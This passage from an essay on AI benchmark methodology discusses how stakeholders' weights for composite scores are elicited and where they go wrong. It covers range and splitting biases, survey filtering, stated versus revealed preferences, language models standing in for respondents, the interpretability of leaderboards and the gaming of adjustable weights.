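People do not adjust that far. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and found that participants made, on average, about a third of the adjustment that the theory requires. At that rate, the respondent in the example would raise safety from 20 points to about 70. A point of safety would then be worth 4.1 and a point of accuracy 5. The same person valued a point of safety at twice a point of accuracy before the weak model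 was added, so adding it would reverse the priority that the weights imply.

Von Nitzsch and Weber found that the shortfall was smaller when they inferred the weights from judgements of whole options than when they asked for ratios directly. Letting participants rely on their own intuitive idea of the range did not produce better weights.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments with three methods. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range. Overall, the weights were adjusted by 12% to 78% of the required amount, and at those extremes the safety weight in the example would be 0.28 or 0.58. Two methods that agree for one set of models can therefore disagree when a new model changes the range.

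Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested critics' complaint that importance weights ignore the range of the alternatives, and found that the weights hardly changed with the range. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no effect of range in five of their six experiments.

This is less of a problem when the evaluator normalises with fixed caps, but importance ratings are still better evidence of how someone ranks their concerns than of the rates at which they would trade one for another.

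### Splitting a metric raises its weight

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked participants to weight three objectives, which the researchers had broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the objectives specified in more detail. The effect appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. The researchers suggest that people think more readily of attributes that are spelled out for them.

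Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) offer a more specific explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. People start by giving every item in front of them an equal share, then move towards their own priorities but stop too soon. A simple version of this idea is:

stated weight = (1 − a) × equal share + a × intended weight

where a is how far the person moves, from 0 to 1. Suppose a lawyer wants safety to count for 30% and moves halfway, so a is 0.5. If the list contains accuracy, safety and speed, safety starts at 33% and ends at 32%. If the list replaces safety with refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and protecting personal data, those three start with 60% between them and end with 45%.

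When a survey groups metrics under headings, the equal shares apply to the headings first. In WebCoderBench, the three headings for how well an application matches the request together have 36% of the pooled weight. If the survey had combined them into one heading out of seven, the Borda count would have given it only 28.6% of the weight (6/21) even if all 141 respondents had ranked it first.

The formula alone is enough to produce that result, even if nobody's thinking is biased. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that weights based only on rank order can easily produce such effects. They also object to drawing conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups, because averages tend towards equal weights and may not describe anyone in the group. Their objection weakens the case that each participant in the splitting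 experiments was biased. It is less reassuring for an evaluator who pools survey answers, because the ranking uses the averages.

An evaluator can measure how much the choice of headings affects the weights by giving half the respondents a questionnaire with some of the headings merged. If the weight on matching the request is 36% with the original headings and 25% with the merged ones, the difference comes from the questionnaire.

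### Who answers, and how carefully

The two-minute filter in the WebCoderBench survey removed 84% of the answers. It removes people who clicked through at random, but probably also some who read fast and already knew their priorities. It keeps anyone who left the page open while doing something else. Knowing the weights from the discarded answers would help, because if they were similar to the weights from the retained answers, the choice of filter would hardly matter.

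Questions about a survey's content screen out inattentive respondents better than completion times do. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners about 12 values, including safety, privacy, fairness and performance. The survey described four uses of AI, and respondents had to identify each one correctly before answering questions about it. The researchers removed everyone who failed more than one of these checks, which left 516 people in the census-matched group, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.

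The census-matched group lost 31% of its members, compared with 20% of each of the other two groups, so the people who remained may no longer match the census. Most of the practitioners volunteered through a call on Twitter, so they may not represent practitioners in general.

Jakesch and colleagues also tested their wording before the survey, in four pilots with 320 participants in total. They replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" and "beneficence" with "social good" because people did not understand the original terms. They dropped "trust" because it overlapped with other values. Terms such as "robustness" and "functional alignment" need similar testing before stakeholders rank them.

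Even respondents who understand the words may not know what they want until they see some output. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) interviewed dietitians, mathematics teachers and people who had used their services. After reading only the request, participants wrote criteria for judging a language model's answer. They could revise these criteria after reading three answers. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had found that people's criteria change as they judge outputs, which is called criteria drift.

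In one study, experts wrote detailed criteria from the request alone, while lay users paid more attention to usability. The study examined which criteria people use, not how much each should count, but weights could also shift once people see outputs. Showing respondents a few good and bad outputs before asking for weights would be an easy precaution.

### Differences between groups and within them

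Jakesch and colleagues asked about values in three ways. Respondents picked the five most important of the 12 values, rated the importance of some values for particular uses, and said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

In the first task, 76% of the census-matched group picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often. Yet when rating the values, practitioners rated fairness slightly lower than the public did, after adjustment for demographics, because they rated nearly everything lower. The difference was 0.06 for fairness and averaged about 0.06 across seven values, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. Weights based on the first task would therefore show a clear difference between the groups on fairness, but weights based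 on the ratings would show little.

The tasks differ in that the first concerned AI in general and the second concerned particular uses. Respondents put performance ahead of fairness for diagnosing disease and recommending films, but fairness ahead of performance for deciding on loans and targeting advertisements. A law firm's weights for drafting contracts may therefore be unsuitable for screening job applicants, even if the same lawyers are responsible for both tasks.

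A group's average rating is a poor guide to any one member's answers. The AI system's use, the respondent's group and the demographic measures together account for only 7% to 15% of the variation in the importance ratings. Practitioners' ratings were 0.05 to 0.10 lower than the public's on six of the seven values, but individual ratings typically differed from the statistical model's predictions by 0.21 to 0.25. Some of that difference comes from people answering carelessly or changing their minds, and measuring how much would require a repeat survey.

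The differences between groups may also partly reflect politics rather than jobs. Among the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched group. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27% of the gap between the two groups' views of fairness. A company that recruits developers through another channel might get a different "developer profile" even if those developers do the same work.

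### What people say and what they reward

An evaluator can also infer weights from the answers people rate highly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares stated and inferred weights using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of several qualities of AI answers on scales from 0 to 100. They then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

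The stated priorities give the seven qualities in the study similar weights. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8. The lowest average was 54.2, for reflecting the participant's own values. Dividing each average by the total gives weights between 10% and 16%.

The ratings separate the features of an answer much more clearly. The table shows how many points a participant's rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, with the other measured features held constant.

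| Feature of the answer | Change in rating | Quality in the survey that it was meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 | None |
| Relevance to the request | +3.7 | Helpfulness |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 | None |
| Coherence | +1.6 | Fluency |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.1 | Safety |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.1 | None |

Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had no question about it. On average, participants who gave a quality higher priority did not reward the matching text feature significantly more than others did.

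That could mean that people do not know what they want, but the text features are also poor measures of the qualities. Chen and colleagues measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, which hardly predicted whether participants found an answer factual. Length predicted it better. So they also measured each model by how factual, safe or creative other participants had found its answers. People who gave a quality higher priority did give higher ratings to the models that others considered strong on it. The effect was small, about 0.9 points on the 100-point scale, compared with a typical spread of 52 points between ratings within one conversation.

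Stated priorities therefore have some connection with behaviour, but they did not help to predict it. In 65.8% of cases, a statistical model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding the participant's stated priorities to the model, and none detectably improved its predictions.

Inferring each person's weights from their other conversations did not help either. The researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated weights from each half, and the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations suggest that people differ consistently, especially in how much they like long answers, but that six conversations are far too few to measure these differences. Given the simulated correlation of 0.04 for length, the usual formula for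 how reliability grows with more data implies that a reliability of 0.8 would take roughly 250 conversations per person. Estimating the average for a large group takes far fewer per person.

Nobody repeated the survey of priorities, so the data cannot show whether the priorities are stable. Chen and colleagues describe two related studies that also found limited value in personal information. *LiteraryTaste* compared 60 readers' stated tastes with the choices each reader made in 100 pairs of creative texts, and found that the stated tastes were of limited use for modelling the choices. *PRISM-X* went back to 530 PRISM participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

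The argument for inferring weights from choices is that choosing forces people to give something up, while sliders let them rate everything as important. But people can reward only what they notice. A reader who prefers a long, confident answer may not know that one of its citations is invented. Hosking and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Inferred weights would carry that mistake into the ranking. They would also be a poor measure of how much people value privacy, because a participant in a short chat never sees the consequences of a leak.

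Stated priorities can cover such hidden faults. A security officer may never have noticed a particular flaw in a model's code and still be right to give secure code a high weight. People's choices are better evidence of their priorities for qualities they can judge for themselves, such as length, layout and tone. For hidden qualities, I would trust the stated priorities of people who know the consequences of a failure, if the evaluator asked them about specific differences between models.

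Concrete questions seem to work better. Participants whose written feedback asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, even when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among helpfulness, factuality and the other qualities did not predict how much they rewarded length.

### Language models in place of respondents

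Surveys are slow and expensive, so some evaluators get the weights from a language model instead. They can prompt it to give its own weights, imitate a particular kind of person, or weight the criteria for a specific task.

Language models' answers about which values matter most are closer to practitioners' than to the public's, so they are not neutral. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked language models the questions from Jakesch and colleagues and focused on the eight models that answered most consistently. As a group, these models picked the same top five values as the practitioners: fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness. The models' rankings of all 12 values correlated at 0.69 to 0.88 with the practitioners' and 0.37 to 0.53 with the public's.

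Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models are generally closer to practitioners than to the public, but this conclusion is based mainly on the first task. When the models rated values for particular uses, their average correlation was 0.68 with practitioners and 0.70 with the public. The result depends on the form of the question, as it did for the human respondents.

The models' stated values were also weak predictors of how they ranked software requirements that embodied six of those values. A value had the same rank in both tasks in 18% of cases, and its two ranks were within two places of each other in 79%. Two random rankings of six values would give 17% and 67%. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares models' abstract choices between 16 values with their decisions in 3,000 dilemmas, and finds that the size of the gap between the two depends on how researchers ask the questions.

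One possible remedy is to ask a model to answer as a lawyer or a designer. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models imitate real employees, the models got some average differences right. Changing a profile between manager and non-manager moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46.

The individual questionnaires were much less realistic. A simple classifier could tell almost all the synthetic respondents from the real ones. A person's answers varied more from question to question than a model's did, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 0.79. The researchers also tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, and four were significant in the synthetic data but absent from the human data. A formula trained on synthetic answers predicted real people's answers worse than guessing the average for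 everyone. Instructing the models to avoid bias did not eliminate these differences, and neither did giving them examples of real answers.

A narrower spread of answers would make the weights more equal. An earlier example turned a lawyer's ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2 into weights of 36, 29, 21 and 14 per cent. Shrinking the spread of those ratings as much as the models did gives 32, 27, 23 and 18 per cent. A synthetic survey could therefore make it look as though stakeholders hardly care which metric counts most, when in fact the model evened out the weights. The human data were about attitudes to work in Lithuania, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a survey about metrics.

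Evaluators have had more success with models that weight criteria for one task at a time. *DnA-Eval* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this approach, asked a model to propose percentage weights for criteria such as accuracy and creativity, then used a calculator to add up the weighted scores. The models sensibly gave creativity more weight for writing than for mathematics. But on two of the four test sets, their rankings of the criteria generally differed more from a crowdworker's than two crowdworkers' rankings differed from each other. The paper did not compare the model's weights with equal weights, so its improved results are not evidence that the weights helped.

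*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared equal weights with weights elicited from GPT-4.1, using six sets of paired answers with a known preferred answer. Equal weights picked the preferred answer in 58% to 81% of cases. Asking GPT-4.1 to assign all the weights at once changed this by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. Asking it which of two criteria mattered more, for every pair and in both orders, raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points. This pairwise method converts the comparisons into weights as AHP does, and queries the model again when they conflict. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each test set.

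Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, found a smaller benefit. They scored AI-written reviews of research literature, using weights inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's choices between pairs of reviews. For outlines of computer science reviews, the weighted scores ordered pairs of systems as seven human experts did in 81.0% of cases, compared with 80.2% for equal weights. Scoring against specific criteria helped far more than weighting them, since an overall score without such criteria agreed with the experts in only 43.9% of cases.

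These experiments test whether weights reproduce typical human preferences, and many of the criteria are uncontroversial. Almost everyone agrees that naming the right capital of France matters more than adding a heading, but people don't agree on how much privacy a hospital should give up for speed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare. Model-written weights could still save stakeholders time as a first draft, although people may adjust someone else's numbers too little, as they seem to do when they start from equal shares.

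## What a composite score tells its reader

Whatever the weights measure, most readers see only the final score. Liu and colleagues call WebCoderBench's overall scores interpretable, which could mean at least three things. Readers may be able to split the score into parts and see where it came from. They may understand what a point stands for, such as a dollar or a correct answer. Or the score may help them choose the right model, which it can fail to do even when they can split it into parts.

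### Splitting a lead into parts

One model's lead over another can be split into one part per metric, just as a single weighted score can. In the three-model example, weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.25 for safety and 0.15 for speed put model A first. The table shows how much each metric adds to A's lead.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead over B | +9.00 | −6.25 | −1.50 | +1.25 |
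| A's lead over C | +12.00 | −1.25 | −6.75 | +4.00 |

A buyer can see that B's better safety result offsets most of A's advantage in accuracy, so the choice between them depends on how much they trust the safety test. Between A and C, the speed test matters more.

Splitting one model's score by metric is less useful, because each metric's share depends on where its scale starts. Accuracy supplies 54 of A's 76.5 points. If guessing gets 25% of the questions right, the evaluator might count only accuracy above 25%. Accuracy would then supply 39 points, but A's lead over B would stay the same.

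The same calculation works on real results from WebCoderBench, where GPT-5-High leads GLM-4.5 by 2.05 hundredths of a standard deviation. GPT-5-High gains 8.5 hundredths on the three perspectives that measure how well an application matches the request, but loses 6.2 on content quality and 2.2 on accessibility. The other four perspectives add 2.0.

In *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, Harman and Scheuerman (2025) proposed a score designed to be split up in this way. Their procedure first checks whether one model beats every other model on a majority of criteria. If none does, it ranks the models on each criterion and adds up Borda points. They demonstrated the Borda scoring on 67 models, using HELM's eight categories of results. The table shows the overall leader and the model with the best accuracy.

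| Category | Cohere Command beta (52.4B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63 | 67 |
| Bias | 56 | 43 |
| Calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | 48 | 19 |
| Efficiency | 41 | 41 |
| Fairness | 64 | 67 |
| Robustness | 62 | 67 |
| Summarisation | 64 | 28 |
| Toxicity | 59 | 53 |
| Total | 457 | 385 |

Llama 2 ranks first on accuracy, fairness and robustness but seventh overall. Harman and Scheuerman attribute its overall rank to calibration, efficiency and summarisation, for which it has no results. Calibration and summarisation account for 65 of the 72 points between it and the leader, so it ranks seventh mostly because it is missing results.

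The split makes that easy to see, but it also shows a flaw in the score. A model gets points even in categories where it has no result, and it gets more when many other models lack a result there too. LLaMA (65B) had no efficiency result but got 41 points for efficiency, while its bias result earned only 8. When Harman and Scheuerman repeated the analysis on 25 smaller models, some pairs of models changed order, partly because missing results now earned different numbers of points.

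The method can also hide weights. Harman and Scheuerman suggest that organisers can reduce a criterion's influence by marking it pass or fail instead of ranking the models on it. With five models, a full ranking separates the best from the worst by 4 points, while pass or fail marking separates them by only 1. A reader who sees only the list of criteria would not notice the difference. The demonstration shows that a reader can explain a model's rank from its parts, but it did not test whether readers choose better models as a result.

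### What a point is worth

A reader can know exactly how a score was calculated without knowing whether a difference between two scores is large. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, and one said, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%." A composite is harder to interpret than MMLU, which is only a percentage of correct answers.

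Liu and colleagues publish their weighted z-scores as percentages, 13.81% for GPT-5-High and 7.89% for MiniMax-M2, and describe the gap as less than 6%. The gap is about 0.06 on a scale of weighted standard deviations, where zero is the average of the systems compared. A reader could easily misread this as MiniMax-M2 being 6% worse.

Changing which systems are compared therefore changes every system's score. GPT-4o is far behind the rest, so leaving it out would raise the average and lower every other system's score by roughly 3 hundredths of a standard deviation. DeepSeek-R1, at 2.4, would probably drop from above average to below it, even though its web pages had not changed. Outsiders also cannot place a new model on the scale, because Liu and colleagues keep the requests and scoring code private.

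Fixed caps, as in SecLens, keep a model's score from changing when the set of compared models changes, but a point that mixes recall, dollars and seconds still has no obvious meaning. When the weights represent trade-off rates, an evaluator can convert a lead into points of one metric by dividing it by that metric's weight. A's lead of 1.25 over B is equivalent to 2.1 points of accuracy (1.25/0.6) or 5 points of safety. Either figure gives a buyer a better idea of the gap than the composite does.

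### Letter grades

Letter grades add a judgement about how good is good enough, although they look easier to understand. Halder and colleagues give an A for a score of at least 75, a B for 60, a C for 50 and a D for 40, without explaining these cutoffs. For the head of security, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets a B with 61.3. Gemini 3 Flash also gets a B, although it scores 12 points higher at 73.3, while Grok Code Fast 1 gets a C with 58.7, only 2.6 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash.

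Under the chief AI officer's weights, all 12 models get a B. If a B required 68 points instead of 60, only four would get one. The engineering head's grades have a worse problem, because the imaginary program that labels all code vulnerable, instantly and for free, would get an A.

A score can also exaggerate small changes if parts of it are graded in steps. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on behavioural experiments, grades some results as 0, 0.5 or 1 according to a statistical test. *CogArena* warns in its appendix that a small change can move the grade by a full step when a result is near the boundary of significance.

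A grade's cut-off needs a reason connected to how the grade will be used. An evaluator could show security officers work from models with different scores and ask which models they would accept with human checking. If most officers accept the models above 65 and reject those below, a B that starts at 65 would mean that most officers would accept the model with human checking. Different roles would probably need different cut-offs.

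### Letting readers set the weights

A score is more useful for choosing a model if it covers the kind of work the reader does. Jung and colleagues sorted the LMArena votes into 53 topics and compared the model ranking in each topic with the overall ranking. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Small samples also lower these correlations, though Jung and colleagues used a statistical adjustment to limit the effect.

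They then built an interface for changing the mix. Users choose topics from a tree on the left and adjust each topic's weight. The right side shows the resulting ranking, with each model's win rate in each topic. Clicking a win rate brings up the prompts behind it.

Ten practitioners, including AI engineers, a security consultant and a university lecturer, each tried the interface in a 45-minute session. They had to think aloud while choosing one of ten models for a scenario such as a customer service chatbot. Several found that a broad topic contained material they did not need. One, looking for a model to teach mathematics, kept the school and early university topics and removed the advanced ones.

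The participants questioned the numbers and adjusted what went into them. One dismissed a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes, and another added related topics to get a larger sample. Two used a button that doubles a topic's weight. Participants also read example prompts to find out why a model was winning.

A study of this size can show what people do with such a tool and which features they find confusing or useful, but not how common each behaviour is. Even if the ten participants were a random sample, two of them using the double-weight button would be consistent with anywhere from about 3% to 56% of practitioners using it. A quarter of practitioners could still make a mistake that none of the ten made.

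Jung and colleagues also had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard and did not track how the chosen models performed at work. The study therefore supports their conclusion that the interface encourages reflection, but does not show that people chose better models.

Changing the weights also does not correct any faults in the votes. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check answers to mathematical questions and kept the 2,143 cases in which the checkers agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. A mathematics teacher who gives all the weight to mathematics therefore still gets a ranking based partly on votes for wrong answers.

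### What people do with scores

Sadeghi and colleagues found that seven of the eight computer scientists they studied chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew. They report that all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough guides. Yet by the paper's own counts, five of the eight had little or no awareness of leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their options.

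Seven of the eight researchers interviewed wanted leaderboards to show cost, and five wanted separate results for different tasks. Some asked for confidence intervals, to tell real differences from noise. All eight preferred leaderboards based on people's votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because the prompts come from real users. Votes may be easier to understand, but the mathematics results show that this does not make them more accurate. The researchers were recruited through one university department and personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what readers might need than of how many need it.

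Practitioners who build products have a different problem. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who evaluate products that use language models, and 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. One reported getting 4.6 out of ten without knowing why. Another asked the developers what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether answers match their source documents, and got no answer.

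Splitting the score into metrics would help these teams only a little, because a low groundedness score could come from the prompt, the search system that finds the documents, the model or a combination of them. A developer usually needs to know the cause of a score to act on it, while a buyer comparing finished models does not.

One team that moderates online content chose the F1 score because it was "the easiest way to have one number", although it expected that colleagues would not understand the measure. F1 combines precision and recall:

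F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system that flags harmful posts with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 score of 0.64, and so does one with the figures reversed. The first misses half of the harmful posts and the second flags many harmless ones, so they need opposite fixes.

van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding early how a product might fail, how the team would notice and what it could change. They also recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. These suggestions come from what seemed to work for some participants and from earlier research, and the study did not test them.

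### Choosing weights after seeing the results

Adjustable weights suit people with different needs. They also let a vendor that has seen the results choose weights that make its model win. In SecLens, the makers of Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus could each truthfully advertise a first place under different profiles. Some first places would arise by luck alone. If 12 equally good models were ranked independently under five profiles, each would have a 35% chance of coming first at least once.

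Buyers can do the same to justify a model they already prefer. A participant in Jung and colleagues' study saw that a MiniMax model did badly at comparing decimal numbers, then gave that topic less weight because students could probably manage it themselves. The participant may have been right about students, but someone who likes a model can find a similar reason to discount almost any weakness.

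There is evidence of similar behaviour in the choice of prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of text-embedding models with their scores on a range of plausible prompts. Most published scores were above the median. The paper likens this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives the result they want, but points out that it need not be deliberate. A developer may just report the prompt that worked best.

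Leaving out an unflattering metric is another way to choose weights after seeing the results. Model providers often publish evaluations selectively, according to *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of language models. But omissions can also be innocent. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and notes that the best models now score so high on MMLU that it barely separates them.

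*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on nine benchmarks that leading developers report with their results on ten that developers do not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the reported benchmarks or choose them strategically. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could miss a modest effect, and it did not examine weights.

Adjustable weights also make a test's scores unreliable sooner when developers keep resubmitting improved models. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied how many hidden test questions an evaluator needs to keep the best reported score accurate. With one fixed set of weights, the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If readers can ask for any weights, it grows exponentially with the number of metrics, up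 to a limit that grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 and the square root by 10.

Each set of weights can have its own best model, so ranking models under several sets lets many more submissions set a record, and developers learn something about the hidden questions from every record. Publishing separate results for each task has the same drawback, since anyone can combine them with any weights.

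Allouah and Duchi also simulated attacks on four benchmarks. The attacker made thousands of submissions, each randomly dividing the questions between two models. When the leaderboard published only new records on the overall average, the attacker got a false win, ranking first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones, in 49% of trials. When it published the task results of every submission that no earlier one dominated, the attacker got a false win in 95% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development, rather than a deliberate attack, causes the problem.

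### Better ways to report a ranking

Fixing the weights before anyone sees the results prevents a vendor from choosing them to win. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed theirs in advance and provided a settings file for users who want other weights. With equal weights, the ranking of their 37 models correlated at 0.99 with the default ranking. The comparison with the statistical method depended more on the weights. The best language model was roughly level with it under the default weights, but clearly ahead when the weights favoured demographic differences and the links between attitudes.

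Weights fixed before scoring can still be wrong for a particular reader. Evaluators also often know how existing models perform, so they can guess which weights will favour which model. Fixing the weights in advance therefore protects best against favouritism when nobody has tested the models yet. A buyer who needs to experiment with weights could do so on last year's models, then write the weights down before scoring the current candidates.

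The buyer could also write down what result would change the decision. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly recommends that developers state publicly, in advance, what sort of evidence would signal a substantial increase in a model's chemical or biological risk. A team that had agreed on what to do about a groundedness score of 0.5 would have found that score harder to ignore.

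Publishing the metric scores beside the composite lets readers apply their own weights. People outside the project can work out how lawyers' or designers' weights change the WebCoderBench ranking only because Liu and colleagues published the breakdown. Publishing these scores conflicts with Allouah and Duchi's finding if developers can keep resubmitting models to the same test. To avoid this conflict, *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam that organisers run centrally. They would publish the rankings, with results for each task, and then release the questions and scoring code for others to check. The next exam would need new questions.

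The report should also state how the evaluator handled missing results. *CogArena* publishes each model's coverage beside its composite and recalculates the ranking under four sets of weights. All four give the same order when every session counts, but second through fourth place can change when only the measurable sessions count. Here the rule for missing data affected the ranking more than the weights did.

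A model's range of ranks shows readers how much its position depends on the choice of profile. In SecLens, Grok Code Fast 1 always ranks between sixth and eighth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranges from fourth to last. The range covers only the profiles that the evaluator included, and one extreme profile can widen it considerably. A narrow range near the top doesn't prove that a model is good. Claude Haiku 4.5 never ranked below fifth, although its verdicts were little better than guesses.

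A leaderboard can report ties where the gaps between scores are too small to matter. WebCoderBench ranks GPT-5-Codex-High ninth and Qwen3-235B tenth on scores of −0.03 and −0.04 hundredths of a standard deviation, and listing them as tied would lose nothing. *compar:IA* (2026) describes positions on the French government's leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, as "indicative rather than definitive". This general warning is honest, but readers cannot tell from it which gaps to ignore.

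A model can tie with two others that do not tie with each other. With 500 accuracy questions and 200 safety prompts, as in the earlier calculation, the 95% margins of error on the leads in the three-model example are between 3.5 and 3.9 points. A's lead of 1.25 over B and B's lead of 2.75 over C are within the margin, so A ties with B and B ties with C. A's lead of 4 over C is just outside it, so A still beats C. The evaluator can handle this by giving each model a range of places. The table shows these ranges, along with each model's range across four sets of weights: the set used for these composites and the three from the opening example. Under one of those three (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2), B and C share second place.

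| Model | Accuracy | Safety | Speed | Composite | Places allowing for test error | Places under the four sets of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 76.5 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 75 | 85 | 60 | 75.3 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 95 | 72.5 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

A buyer who saw only the composite would pick A. With the full table, a buyer who shares the published priorities can see that B is about as good a choice, and a buyer who cares most about speed can see that C is by far the fastest.
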